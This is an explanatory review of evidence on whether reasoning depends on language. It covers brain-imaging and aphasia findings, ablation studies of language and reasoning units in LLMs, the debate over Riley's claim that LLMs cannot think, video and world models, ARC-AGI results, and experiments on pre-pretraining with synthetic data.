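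Reasoning about other minds is their best example. Adults with aphasia have no pronounced difficulty with it, but deaf children without a sign language do. We would expect this pattern if people learn what others think largely by being told, and can manage without language once they have learned. But the children's difficulty could also come mainly from a lack of social experience, so the example makes it plausible, but doesn't prove, that language helps this ability develop.

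The first of Fedorenko and colleagues' two replies about development is that babies, crows, elephants, and octopuses and their relatives solve problems without language. This rules out the claim that all reasoning comes from language, but Lupyan and colleagues don't make that claim. They expect language to matter for the more distinctively human abilities, such as analogy and a sophisticated understanding of other minds.

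The other reply is that language and reasoning are already separate in children's brains by about the age of four. If early reasoning relied on the language network, the two should overlap more at first. But children have been talking for years by then. Fedorenko and colleagues list as an open question what happens between six months and three years, when children learn their first words and start to use them, because it is hard to get toddlers to lie still in a scanner. Most of the effects that Lupyan and colleagues attribute to language would occur in this period. Kean and colleagues also say that their research does not address the role of language in learning to reason.

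### Running the same test on language models

In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025) applied the localizer to language models. They gave each model 240 twelve-word sentences and 240 strings of twelve non-words from the neuroscience experiments, and recorded the activity of its units. A unit is one of the numbers that each layer passes to the next, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model has 131,072 units. The researchers defined each model's "language network" as the units whose activity for sentences most exceeded their activity for non-words.

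When the researchers disabled the top 1% of these units, the model Mistral-7B continued "The quick brown fox" with "foxfool foolfoolfoolfool". It still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog" when they disabled the same number of randomly chosen units. Across ten models, disabling just 0.125% of units greatly lowered scores on tests of grammar and language understanding, while disabling random units made very little difference. The language units also responded more to sentences than to arithmetic or computer code, as the human network does.

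The method worked less well for other abilities. The researchers looked for reasoning units by comparing hard with easy arithmetic, and for social units by comparing stories about false beliefs with stories about out-of-date photographs. Disabling the reasoning units hurt performance on difficult mathematics problems more than disabling random units in only three of ten models, and disabling the social units did so for questions about beliefs in only four. No model had more than about 13 billion parameters, and each ability had only one test, so the models may have lacked these separate systems or the researchers may have failed to find them.

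The experiment also differs from aphasia because a person who has lost language can still look at a puzzle, while a text-only model can take in a problem only through language. AlKhamissi and colleagues note that without its language units, the model can't do any task. The experiment therefore shows that the units matter for language, but not whether the model's reasoning would survive without them.

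### Separating grammar from reasoning

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), with Fedorenko as one of the senior authors, avoided this problem in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*. They used 46 tasks of four kinds: language, formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and code), reasoning about physical objects, and social reasoning. Each item had two versions that differed only in a detail that changed the answer, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, or "the key" and "the keys" before a choice between "is" and "are".

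The most direct way to find out which neurons matter is activation patching: copying a neuron's activity from one version into the model's run on the other, and seeing whether the answer changes. Doing this for every neuron in a large model would take far too long, so the researchers used an approximation. Each neuron $i$ gets the score

$$a_i = (z_i^{\text{original}} - z_i^{\text{alternative}})\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i}$$

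where $z_i$ is the neuron's activity and $L$ measures how strongly the model prefers one answer to the other. A neuron scores highly only if its activity differs between the two versions and the answer is sensitive to that difference.

In six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters, tasks of the same kind shared 12.9% of their most important neurons on average, and tasks of different kinds shared 3.0%. The researchers then tested the approximation directly by overwriting the top 0.1% of neurons for one task and measuring the model's accuracy on all the others.

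| Neurons disrupted | Loss of accuracy on tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4% | under 0.5% |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0% | 3.0% |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0% | 4.1% |
| Social reasoning | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Disrupting a model's language neurons led it to make grammatical mistakes, but it mostly reasoned as before. When its physical reasoning neurons were disrupted instead, it drew wrong conclusions in good English.

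The earlier experiment found that models without their language units could do nothing, which seems to conflict with the later result. The two experiments probably picked out different units. The later one used two versions of each problem with almost the same wording. A neuron that helps the model read any English sentence will be about equally active in both, so it gets a low score. The neurons that Han and colleagues call language neurons are involved in particular points of grammar and word meaning, such as whether to write "is" or "are". The result is strong evidence that models process those points separately from reasoning, but it doesn't show that they could reason without being able to read.

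Tasks of the same kind also tend to use the same words, which might explain the shared neurons. Han and colleagues checked this with GPT-2, a much older model that represents the meanings of social and physical words but can't do the reasoning tasks. In GPT-2, language was separate from everything else, but the three kinds of reasoning were not separate from each other. The divisions between kinds of reasoning therefore seem to come with the ability to solve the problems. Another 2026 study, by Hanna and colleagues, also found some separation between grammatical tasks and those that need knowledge or reasoning. Mahowald and colleagues were right, then, that a division of this sort might form during training without engineers building it in.

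Han and colleagues suggest that any system that has to solve many kinds of problem will tend to divide up the work, so that learning one thing doesn't overwrite another. Brains may specialise partly to save energy, but models specialise even though nothing in their training penalises them for using more neurons. Han and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of wings in bats and birds. Brains and models are a little less independent than that, because the models learned from text written by people with specialised brains.

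### One source, several systems

*From Language to Cognition* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) reports the other relevant experiment, which followed eight models from the Pythia family through their training. The models have between 14 million and 6.9 billion parameters and learn only by predicting text. The researchers examined each one at 34 points over about 300 billion tokens of training. At each point, they used the activity of the model's language units to predict the brain activity of people reading or hearing the same material, and checked the predictions on new stories or topics.

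The models' match with the human language network rose quickly and levelled off after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training. Scores on grammar tests levelled off at about the same time, near 4 billion tokens. Scores on tests of world knowledge, common sense, and social and physical reasoning started rising later and kept rising after the match with the brain had levelled off. The researchers left the three smallest models out of that comparison because they barely beat chance on many of these tests. Models with random weights already reached about half the match of trained ones, so learning accounts for only part of it.

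These results support Fedorenko and colleagues' view that the language network handles grammar but not reasoning. If it handled both, the models should have kept becoming more like it as they learned to reason, but the abilities they acquired after grammar did not increase the resemblance. The results also support Lupyan and colleagues' view that other abilities can come from learning language. The Pythia models had no senses, bodies or reward for solving problems, and they acquired both grammar and the later abilities by predicting text.

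So at least one kind of learner can get much more from text than the human language network does. The larger models that Han and colleagues tested were also first trained to predict text, then instruction-tuned, and they ended up using largely different neurons for grammar and reasoning. Separate mechanisms in a model therefore don't show that they developed without language. Children may be different, since they have senses and evolved abilities to build on. But the separation of language and thought in the adult brain isn't enough to show that thought developed without language, because the same inference fails for language models, the one case where we know what the learner was trained on.

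### Does the brain evidence show that language models can't think?

In November 2025 Benjamin Riley, founder of the venture Cognitive Resonance, argued in The Verge that it does. The essay circulated widely. A US federal court cited it within days, according to *The Larger Language Mistake*, a reply to Riley by rollofthedice2. Landymore's *Large Language Models Will Never Be Intelligent, Expert Says* summarises Riley's four-step argument.

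1. In people, language and thought use different parts of the brain, and people who lose their language can still think.
2. A large language model is a model of language, which it learns by finding patterns in huge amounts of text.
3. Such models therefore "emulate the communicative function of language" but not thinking or reasoning.
4. More text and more computing power will therefore not give them intelligence that equals or surpasses ours.

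The first step is well supported for adults, and the second is a reasonable description of pretraining. The third doesn't follow from them without an extra premise, roughly that a system that learns from language can learn only what the human language network does. Riley gives no evidence for this premise from neuroscience, and it's hard to see how a brain scan could provide any, since scans show which areas people use when they think but not what another kind of system could learn from the text people then write.

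According to the brain evidence, a mathematician works out a proof mostly outside her language network and uses that network to write it up. The written proof still contains the steps of her reasoning, so a system that learns to predict the next line of many such proofs may have to learn something about how the steps follow from each other. Researchers can find out whether it does only by studying the system.

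rollofthedice2 makes a similar point with Fedorenko and colleagues' own word, "reflects". A reflection has to have some of the structure of the thing it reflects. If language is an efficient code for sharing thoughts, as they argue, then it carries a good deal of information about those thoughts, and two systems can be separate in the brain without the information being separate in the text. This reply shows that Riley's conclusion doesn't follow from his evidence. It doesn't show that models recover the information, which is why the Pythia results matter more. Those models kept improving at tasks that people do largely outside the language network, which is what Riley's missing premise says can't happen.

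Riley also argued that a person who loses language can still think, but a language model without language has nothing left. rollofthedice2 replied that nothing remains of a brain without neural activity either. Removing all text from a model also removes its senses, its memory of training and its only means of answering. A closer equivalent of aphasia is damage to the parts of a trained model that handle language. When Han and colleagues did this for grammar, the model's reasoning mostly survived.

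Riley has replied to his critics that people know many things they can't put into words, such as how to ride a bicycle, so text is a limited record of what we know. He also says that intelligence is a vague idea, that the human brain is the best standard available for it, and that artificial neural networks began as an attempt to model the brain. His point about unwritten knowledge is serious, and it doesn't depend on where language sits in the brain. It gives a reason to expect gaps in what models can do, particularly in physical skills, but no reason to expect that a model can't do logic or mathematics, where people write down far more of what they know. The brain may be a sensible standard for what a system should be able to do, but that doesn't mean every system has to do it in the same way.

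Riley ends the essay by arguing that scientists make breakthroughs when they become dissatisfied with existing ideas, whereas a model can only rearrange the vocabulary it was trained on and remains a "dead-metaphor machine". rollofthedice2 objects that Einstein too worked with ideas from Mach, Maxwell, Lorentz and others, and that nobody has shown creativity to be more than recombination plus inference. Later results are stronger evidence against Riley's claim than this objection. In 2026 a model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, and OpenAI and Anthropic each published a model's computer-checked refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis. Someone could still call the unit distance proof a rearrangement, since it used existing number theory, but then rearranging existing ideas is enough to settle questions that mathematicians had been unable to answer for decades.

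When pressed, Riley defends a narrower claim, that "scaling up linguistic data will not be sufficient" to produce the all-knowing machines that some executives promise. The mathematical results don't refute this, because the models that produced them had received reasoning training as well as pretraining on text. The planning tests lend it some support, since the large gains came with models trained to reason. But this extra training rewarded correct answers, and the models still worked largely in text. The position of the language network in the human brain would not have led anyone to predict that models could improve this way.

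## Have systems trained without language reached general reasoning?

In 2024, Rothschild looked at large networks trained on video, games or puzzles instead of text, and found none that reasoned well across subjects. Looking at such networks is one way to check whether language models reason well mainly because they are large and expensive, rather than because they learned from text. Rothschild based an argument about language and thought on the difference in reasoning between the two kinds of network.

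### Rothschild's argument

The argument assumes that language models draw reasonable inferences about many subjects, while networks without extensive language training do not. Networks that recognise faces, drive cars or play Go do very well without text, but each only in its own area. A network needs hundreds of hours of practice to play one video game well, and as of 2024 no amount of earlier training had let one learn a new game as quickly as a person does.

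Rothschild's explanation is that language makes inference tractable, meaning that a computer can do it with a feasible amount of work. In his example of the stolen bicycle, a witness could send you the words "your bicycle has been stolen", whose 24 letters take 192 bits (224 with the spaces). Or the witness could send 15 seconds of video. At 100 kilobytes a second, which is low quality, the video takes

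$$15 \times 100{,}000 \times 8 = 12{,}000{,}000 \text{ bits},$$

more than 50,000 times as much. Half a minute of such video takes up nearly as much storage as *War and Peace*.

The video carries much more information than the sentence, which is useful only to a reader who already knows what bicycles and theft are. File size also depends on the encoding, and a program that predicts English well could store the sentence in far fewer than 192 bits. Rothschild's point is only that text can convey just the theft using very little data.

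The difference matters for prediction because a predictor has to spread its probability over everything that might come next. A language model typically chooses among tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens, while a black-and-white picture of only 10 by 10 pixels has $2^{100}$ possible versions, about $10^{30}$. Most of these look like noise, and a good predictor learns to give them almost no probability, so Rothschild notes that the real issue is how predictable the possibilities are, not their number. But a video predictor still has to deal with shadows and passing cars that are irrelevant to the theft. It also has to discover useful categories, such as owner and thief, before it can reason with them, whereas a language model gets those categories ready-made as words.

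Compactness alone is not enough. Chess notation is also compact, but it can describe only chess, while language can describe almost anything people care about.

The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued that language is compressed because mouths are slow, and that the brain doesn't need compression because "thick cables" connect its parts. Rothschild replies that compression could help thinking too, since it is hard to draw inferences from too much detail, however fast the detail arrives. He concludes only that language may make some inferences much easier for people. The models can't show whether the benefit comes from knowing a language or from the huge amount of information they absorb while learning it.

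### What would refute the premise

Rothschild names two results that would prove him wrong. One is a video predictor, with no language model and no language in its training, that continues videos in ways that show strong reasoning about causes, agents and numbers. The other is a game-playing system, also without language, that learns new video and board games about as fast as people do. In a light revision of his paper in May 2026, he added that neither reasoning models nor world models such as V-JEPA 2 would significantly change his argument.

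Few recent systems are a clean test, because text can enter through captions in the training data, written prompts, or an attached language model.

### Video models on untrained tasks

The best-known evidence that video models can reason comes from Veo 3, a video generator from Google DeepMind. In *Video models are zero-shot learners and reasoners*, Wiedemer, Li and colleagues (2025) gave it a starting image and a written instruction for 62 tasks it had not been trained to do, and measured its performance on seven tasks in more detail. One of the seven was to move a red circle through a maze to a green one without crossing a wall. With ten attempts at each 5-by-5 maze, Veo 3 solved 78% of the mazes and its predecessor, Veo 2, solved 14%. Veo 3 could also complete visual analogies in which an object changed colour or size, but it did worse than chance when the object was reflected or rotated.

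Text plays a large part in these results. The instructions are in English, and on the symmetry task with random patterns, accuracy differed by 64 percentage points between the best and worst wording. Google's software also passes each instruction through a language model that rewrites it, and Wiedemer and colleagues think it probably solved the Sudoku puzzles. When they gave the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro the starting images for three other tasks, including the mazes, it couldn't reliably solve them, so the video generator probably contributed some ability of its own. But the generator had learned to make videos that match written descriptions, so we can't tell whether it would have had that ability without language.

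Other researchers have been less impressed. In *Are Video Models Ready as Zero-Shot Reasoners?*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Veo 3 could follow short, simple paths but took wrong turns in mazes with many branches, and they judged video models "not yet reliable" as reasoners. Newer models are better but still make many mistakes. In *VGI-Bench*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested models on 27 kinds of task, such as untying a knot, and multiplied each video's score for progress towards the goal by its score for following the rules. The best model, Seedance 2.0, scored 51.0 out of 100 overall and 44.6 on puzzles. These models generate a video by removing random noise in steps, and the later steps mostly sharpened an early guess instead of correcting it.

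A correct video is weak evidence that the video generator did the reasoning, because a language component can supply much of it. In *From Evaluation to Enhancement*, Luo, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a vision-language model to work out the solution in words from the starting image and write it into the video generator's prompt. They did not change the generator, Wan2.2, but its average score on a reasoning test rose from 26.65 to 44.48, and its score on spatial problems rose from 1.32 to 36.25.

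Training on puzzles helps as well. The model in *ViDecide* (2026) learned to generate a solution frame by frame and to stop when it had finished, and it solved 77.9% of problems in the puzzle FlowFree. Two earlier video models, also trained on large amounts of reasoning data, solved only 11.3% and 7.7% of a set of multi-step tasks. If a model needs this much training to solve a kind of puzzle, its success there is weak evidence that it can reason in general.

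All of these tests require the model to make a video, so a model might understand an event but draw it badly. Xie, Li and colleagues (2026), in *YoCausal*, avoided this with a method from research on infants, who show surprise when a film of one thing causing another runs backwards. The researchers added noise to real videos and measured how well each model could remove it, treating a larger error as greater surprise. They calculated the share of videos for which the reversed version surprised the model more, where guessing would give 50%. Then they took the difference

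$$\text{CCI} = \text{share}_{\text{causal}} - \text{share}_{\text{non-causal}},$$

where a causal video might show a hammer shattering a vase and a non-causal one a car cruising along a road. A model that had learned only which way time usually runs should score about zero. Several of the 13 models scored above zero, but people were well ahead at telling forwards from backwards. Some models that were good at that, such as LTX-Video, had a poor CCI. The better models therefore seem to have learned something about causes, though all 13 are text-to-video models.

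The video evidence does not meet Rothschild's first condition. The models reason too unreliably, and even a perfect score would not meet the condition, because the training of every model involved language.

### World models

A world model is a network that predicts how its surroundings will change, often in response to an action. Meta's V-JEPA 2 is the best example of a world model trained without text. According to the survey *World Models* (2026), it trained on over a million hours of internet video. The training program hides part of a video, and the network predicts an abstract description of the missing part instead of its pixels. This way, the network can learn to ignore irrelevant details that it can't predict.

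After further training on fewer than 62 hours of robot video, V-JEPA 2 could plan the movements of real robot arms without using language or training on the particular task. The developers connected the network to a language model only so that it could answer questions about videos. The system seems to have learned something about how objects behave and, to a lesser extent, about what people do. Its top five predictions of a person's next action in a kitchen included the right one about 40% of the time. But *V-JEPA 2* (2025) reports that the robot planner needs someone to supply the intermediate goals. Being able to move a cup towards a goal that someone else has chosen falls far short of being able to combine facts about agents, numbers and causes.

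Google DeepMind's Genie models generate worlds that a user can explore. The first, from 2024, learned from unlabelled videos of platform games, while Genie 3, from 2025, builds a world from a written description. The models do not themselves solve problems in these worlds, so they are not good tests of reasoning.

Good perception and some kinds of planning don't require training on language. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) reviews image networks trained without captions that match or beat CLIP, a well-known network trained with captions, when used as the vision component of systems that answer questions about pictures and charts. Another network plans in sequences of images and beats text-based planning on spatial tasks. These results refute stronger claims about the need for language, but Rothschild never said that perception or these kinds of planning required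 it. A system that answers questions about a chart also still needs some component to interpret the question.

### Learning new games as fast as people

The games of ARC-AGI-3 are close to an ideal test of Rothschild's second condition, because players have to discover the rules for themselves. Their scores also depend on how quickly they learn. If a good first-time human player finishes a level in $h$ actions and the system takes $a$, the system scores $(h/a)^2$ for that level, up to a cap (*ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A system that takes 100 actions where the person took 10 therefore scores 1%.

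In 2025 the organisers held a preview competition with six games. The best entry, StochasticGoose, was an image-processing network that learned by trial and error and used no language. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) gives its score as 12.58%, while most of the more than 1,200 people who played succeeded. The system could try many actions, since the limits described in *Graph-Based Exploration for ARC-AGI-3 Interactive Reasoning Tasks* (2025) allowed up to 96,000 steps in a single game.

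Systems such as GPT-6 have since matched people on ARC-AGI-3, so Rothschild's remark that no AI system could learn new games at a human rate is out of date, at least for games of this kind. But his premise looks stronger, because these systems were trained heavily on language.

The games show only a grid of coloured squares, with no words, so any language involved comes from the player. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had language models write each game's rules as a computer program, test the program against what had happened so far, and use it to plan. With two Claude models, this method scored 98.98% on the 25 public games. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) points out that a model trained on vast amounts of Python brings its knowledge of language and code to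 a puzzle meant to be purely visual.

Some of language models' early failures on these games may have come from misreading the grid. *DiG-bench* (2026) introduced new games with roughly the same logic as five from ARC-AGI-3, but presented as short strings of text. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed an average of 29 steps per level, and people needed 47. The copies were not exact because some of the original logic is spatial.

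One result could still count against Rothschild. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that Tufa Labs won the year's ARC-AGI-3 competition with a score of 72.56%, using an open-source solution that runs offline. If the solution used no pretrained language model, it would come close to meeting the second condition, but if it relied on one, the result would support Rothschild's premise.

### Tiny networks that solve puzzles

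Each of the earlier ARC puzzles (ARC-AGI-1) shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. In 2025 some very small networks did surprisingly well on these puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which has 27 million parameters (adjustable numbers), scored 40.3%, according to *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026). *Less is More* (Jolicoeur-Martineau, 2025) then reported 45% for a simpler network with only 7 million. That network beat language models such as DeepSeek R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro with less than 0.01% of their parameters.

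*ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes how this second network, the Tiny Recursive Model, repeatedly improves a guess. The network starts with the puzzle $x$, a first answer $y$ and a set of working numbers $z$. It updates $z$ several times using $x$, $y$ and the current $z$, then uses the new $z$ to revise $y$. It can repeat this cycle up to 16 times. The network receives no text, so finding at least some abstract rules requires neither language nor a large network.

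But the Tiny Recursive Model learned from puzzles and can only do puzzles. It can't take in a question about a tilted table. It also scored only 8% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Faisal reports that the best competition entry had reached 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2 by December 2026.

*Can machines reason non-verbally?* (Saeed, Tse and colleagues, 2026) describes a more general method, in which a system produces possible solutions, a second network scores them, and the system keeps or refines the best. For one family of visual IQ puzzles, the researchers trained the scoring network on many kinds of puzzle and then on 32 examples of the kind in the test. The system beat people on 379 new puzzles. With 64 labelled scans, a version of the method outlined prostate tumours about as well as a trained clinician. The method can be used for different tasks, but the ability learned on one doesn't transfer to another,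 since each task needs its own examples and further training.

### The matched comparison

The systems compared above differ in size, design, training data and purpose. Comparing networks trained on language with networks trained only on other data, as Lupyan and colleagues propose, would be a direct test. They predict that the networks without language could develop the kinds of intelligence found in other animals but would struggle with analogies, a sophisticated understanding of other minds, and learning a wide range of skills unrelated to survival.

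Acuaviva, Davtyan and colleagues (2025) made the closest attempt in *Rethinking Visual Intelligence*. They froze a video model with 5 billion parameters and a language model with 4 billion, then trained small add-on modules of the same type for each task. The video model received each puzzle as a picture, and the language model received the same grid as a string of text. On ARC-AGI-1, with two attempts per puzzle, the video model solved 16.75% and the language model 8.00%. After training on 100 examples of finding a short path across a grid, the video model drew a connected path 87% of the time and the language model 20.5%. The video model also did better at four of five games, including Sudoku, while the language model did better at chess, probably because people have written so much about it.

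These results count against the idea that language is the best preparation for every kind of abstract problem. They don't show what a network can do without language, because the video model had learned to generate videos from text. Acuaviva and colleagues gave it the same neutral text input every time, which kept hints out of the prompt but couldn't remove what the model had already learned from captions. The tasks also favoured the video model, since they all used grids, which are easier to process as pictures. None tested reasoning about other people's beliefs, where Lupyan and colleagues expect language to matter a great deal.

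A proper version would train both networks from scratch with the same design and computing budget, remove captions and visible writing from the video, and test them on agents, numbers and causes as well as space. No experiment described here comes close to meeting these conditions.

### How much does the gap prove?

Networks that learn without language may be behind because fewer people have tried to make them general. Companies want products that customers can instruct in words, so they have little reason to build a general video model that can't read. Rothschild replies that game playing is a major area of commercial research and that huge amounts of video are available. He is right that video is plentiful. At his rate of 100 kilobytes a second, a million hours of it comes to 360 terabytes, while the 10.6 trillion tokens used to train Mellum2 come to about 42 terabytes at four bytes each.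 But he admits that it isn't clear what kind of training would teach a network to continue videos sensibly. Language models were poor reasoners too until researchers found methods that worked at scale, and the jump from Veo 2 to Veo 3 shows how quickly a field can move. The lack of a general reasoner trained without language is therefore only moderate evidence that language is special.

Text-trained models might also be ahead simply because text is plentiful and easy to train on. This is close to Rothschild's own explanation, but it doesn't settle whether video models could catch up. If the only advantage of text is that it takes less computing to learn from, they should catch up as computing gets cheaper. But if the advantage is that people have already done much of the reasoning and written it down, training on video with more computing may not close the gap. Experiments with artificial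 training data that contains no words can help distinguish these possibilities.

Animals and infants can reason without words, and Saeed and colleagues point out that children reason about space, number and causes long before they talk. Rothschild accepts this and says the only dispute is over how strong such reasoning is. His premise is about AI systems, which lack animals' inherited brain structure and experience of acting in the world. A video model may therefore reason badly because it lacks those things, and adding language may be only one way to compensate.

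A fair test is also hard to design. Wordless puzzles suit a network trained without text, but *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* argues that they leave out much of human reasoning, which is about categories and relations that can't be seen. A game-playing system could fully meet Rothschild's second condition without having any concept of a debt or a promise.

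## Does the ability come from the form of language or from what people wrote?

A model trained on text learns from both linguistic form and cultural content. Linguistic form is the grammar, nesting, repetition and uneven word frequencies found in text on any subject. Cultural content is the knowledge, concepts and methods that people have written down. Either could explain why models trained on text reason better than networks trained on video or puzzles.

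If the ability comes mainly from the form of language, a model should learn much of what it needs for reasoning from sequences that have structure but no meaning, such as long strings of matched brackets. In *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata*, Lee, Han and colleagues (2026) suspect that text is good training data because of its structure. They hope eventually to train models on artificial data and then add a small, carefully chosen body of text to supply the meanings. If the ability comes mainly from what people wrote, meaningless sequences should help very little, and a model should reason worse when its training text is fluent but short on knowledge or worked methods.

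### Training on sequences without meaning

Papadimitriou and Jurafsky (2020), in *Learning Music Helps You Read*, trained LSTMs, an older kind of network than the transformers behind today's language models, on data that was not human language. They then froze the part of each network that relates one token to another, and let it learn only a new vocabulary, Spanish. Finally they measured its perplexity on Spanish text:

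$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log P(\text{token}_i \mid \text{token}_1, \ldots, \text{token}_{i-1})\right)$$

A perplexity of 100 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. A lower perplexity means the model predicts the text better.

| First training data | Perplexity on Spanish |
|---|---|
| Random words, all equally common | 514 |
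| Random words, as common as in Spanish | 493 |
| Piano music | 256 |
| Nested pairs of symbols | 171 |
| Java code without comments | 139 |

Realistic word frequencies hardly helped, but music nearly halved the perplexity, although it used only 310 different tokens and shared none with Spanish. *Listen and Chant Before You Read* (2026) also finds that music helps, and suggests that this is because notes form phrases and sections much as words form clauses and paragraphs. But Papadimitriou and Jurafsky found that pairs of symbols worked just as well when they crossed freely as when they nested, so the network may only have needed practice with sequences in which an early item determines a later one.

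Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2024), in *Intelligence at the Edge of Chaos*, used data even less like language. An elementary cellular automaton is a row of cells, each 0 or 1, in which each cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules for updating the cells. Some produce a blank or repeating row, some produce near-random noise, and a few produce intricate patterns. The researchers trained a separate GPT-2 model on data from each rule they selected. They then froze the models and trained new input and output layers for puzzles with moving shapes and for predicting chess moves. Models trained on more complex patterns generally did better, though some of the most chaotic rules gave poor results. Zhang and colleagues conjecture that "creating intelligence may require only exposure to complexity".

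The experiment supports the much weaker claim that complex patterns seem to leave a network better prepared to learn, but the network still can't reason about anything in particular. Nearly all the models solved the shape puzzles with enough practice, so the scores compare how quickly they learned. Each model also had to be fitted to each task separately, and it learned chess from the recorded games of strong players.

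### Artificial data before text

Most later experiments use "pre-pretraining", a short stage of training on artificial data before ordinary pretraining on text. Four groups of researchers tried different kinds of artificial data.

*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) trained models on sequences of brackets, and got the best results when pairs could cross, as in ([{])}, as well as nest, as in ([{}]). *Procedural Pretraining* (Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) used the output of simple procedures, such as sorting a list or deleting its duplicates. Lee and colleagues used a more elaborate automaton, a 12-by-12 grid in which each cell takes one of ten values. A small random network sets the rule for each sequence, so the model has to infer a new rule every time. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) used formal proofs built from 247 patterns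 of inference, such as deriving Q from P and "if P then Q".

| Source | Artificial data | Model size (parameters) | Effect on predicting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues | Crossing brackets | 1 billion | Same loss with 33% fewer tokens |
| Jiang and colleagues | Simple procedures | About 100 million; some tests up to 1.3 billion | Same loss with 55% of the ordinary text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics |
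| Lee and colleagues | Automata on a grid | 400 million to 3 billion | Mostly 4–6% lower perplexity |
| Cheng and colleagues | Logical proofs | 254 million | About 1% lower perplexity |

The benefit depends on the rules behind the data. When Jiang and colleagues shuffled the symbols in the artificial sequences, small models lost the whole benefit on tests such as recalling an item from a list. Hu and colleagues found that imitation brackets, which had the right frequencies of single symbols, pairs or triples but ignored the matching rule, worked less well than real ones. Random strings made the models worse at predicting text than no first stage. So did a language in which the second half of each string copies the first, although it improved their grammar scores. Even the real brackets were harmful in large amounts, and models did worse on some grammar tests after training on them.

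A model that predicts text slightly better does not necessarily reason better. Lee and colleagues tested a model with 1.6 billion parameters on school mathematics problems and counted a problem as solved if any of 32 attempts was right. Training on the automata raised its score from 36.6% to 37.9%. The improvement on one programming test was not statistically significant. The gain was much larger on a mixed set of reasoning tasks, where the model scored 36.5% within four attempts, compared with 25.9% without the automata.

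Cheng and colleagues report a bigger effect. After 100 billion tokens of text, their model trained first on logical proofs averaged 87.4% on 17 basic tasks, including reading comprehension and word formation, while the model trained only on text averaged 77.3%. They kept only tasks on which at least one of the models given artificial data had reached 80%, which favours those models. But this selection can't explain why the model trained first on proofs did better than the one trained first on brackets, which averaged 80.3%. Those two models had exactly the same perplexity, so the kind of structure may matter for some skills even when it doesn't affect perplexity.

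### How much of the gain is real?

Two larger studies from the autumn of 2026 partly disagree. In *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026) trained models of up to 7 billion parameters, some on as many as 100 billion tokens. Training on brackets first raised average scores on ten general tests by about one percentage point in models of up to 3 billion parameters, and by 0.6 points in the 7-billion-parameter model. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on brackets first did slightly better after 63 billion tokens of text than a model of the same size trained without brackets did after 84 billion.

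Grammar doesn't seem to be the cause. Scores on grammar tests went up and down without a pattern, while the models became more reliable at repeating a list of nouns from earlier in a passage. Matching a closing bracket to its opening one requires a similar search backwards, and so does predicting a cell of an automaton from the previous grid. Removing duplicates only requires a running record of which symbols have appeared, and it lowered average scores by 7.2 points. But Jiang and colleagues found duplicate removal helpful in smaller models, which is hard to reconcile with this result, so it is plausible but not settled that the ability comes from learning to retrieve earlier information.

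Stern, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Pre-pretraining*, tested whether the computing power would have been better used for training on text. They tried brackets, automata, a new retrieval task and computer code, and replacing part of the text training with any of these never improved the model's predictions. This held even when they had only 100 million tokens of text and more training on text meant repeating the same text.

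They also found that some earlier gains depended on how the experimenters had set the network's starting weights. They reproduced one of Lee and colleagues' experiments and got a 5.4% improvement from the automata. When they then reduced the random starting values for the numbers that represent each token, the ordinary model improved by 9.0% and the automata no longer gave any advantage.

Lee and colleagues' most surprising claim is that a first stage of training on 164 million automaton tokens beats one on 1.6 billion tokens of text. In such comparisons, researchers usually restart the training algorithm after the first stage of text, before starting the second. Stern and colleagues also found that this restart made the text-trained model worse, so the comparison may have put text at a disadvantage.

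The two groups disagree partly because they asked different questions. Yamaguchi and colleagues added the artificial data on top of the text, which took about 1% more computing in the longest runs, and looked mainly at test scores. But Stern and colleagues also looked at test scores and found no gain when they trained a model with 881 million parameters on 50 billion tokens, so the results partly conflict. Even if Yamaguchi and colleagues are right, a gain of about a point is far too small to explain why language models reason.

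Artificial data did clearly help when text was very scarce. With 50 or 100 million tokens of text, roughly as much language as a person might learn from, adding brackets and automata improved predictions even with the best starting weights, as long as they didn't replace any of the text. The benefit disappeared at 1 billion tokens. A learner with as little language as a child may therefore benefit from already being good at tracking structure, but a commercial model gets enough practice at this from text.

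These results count against the idea that linguistic form alone produces general reasoning. The structure that helps isn't particular to language, since automata have no grammar. Every model in the pre-pretraining experiments still had to learn from text or other material written by people before it could do the general tests.

### Fluency is cheaper than knowledge

Researchers can also keep the text fluent while reducing what it contains. In 2023, Ronen Eldan and Yuanzhi Li of Microsoft Research did this with TinyStories, a collection of short stories that use only words a typical three- or four-year-old knows. Models with fewer than 10 million parameters, trained on these stories, could write consistent stories several paragraphs long with nearly perfect grammar. The models also showed some reasoning, but only about the kinds of things that happen in the stories.

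TinyStories shows that a model can become fluent without being large or having broad knowledge. It doesn't test form without content, because even a story about a lost toy has people who want things and events that cause other events. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also wrote the stories, so the small models learned from the output of models that had already been trained on much of what people have written.

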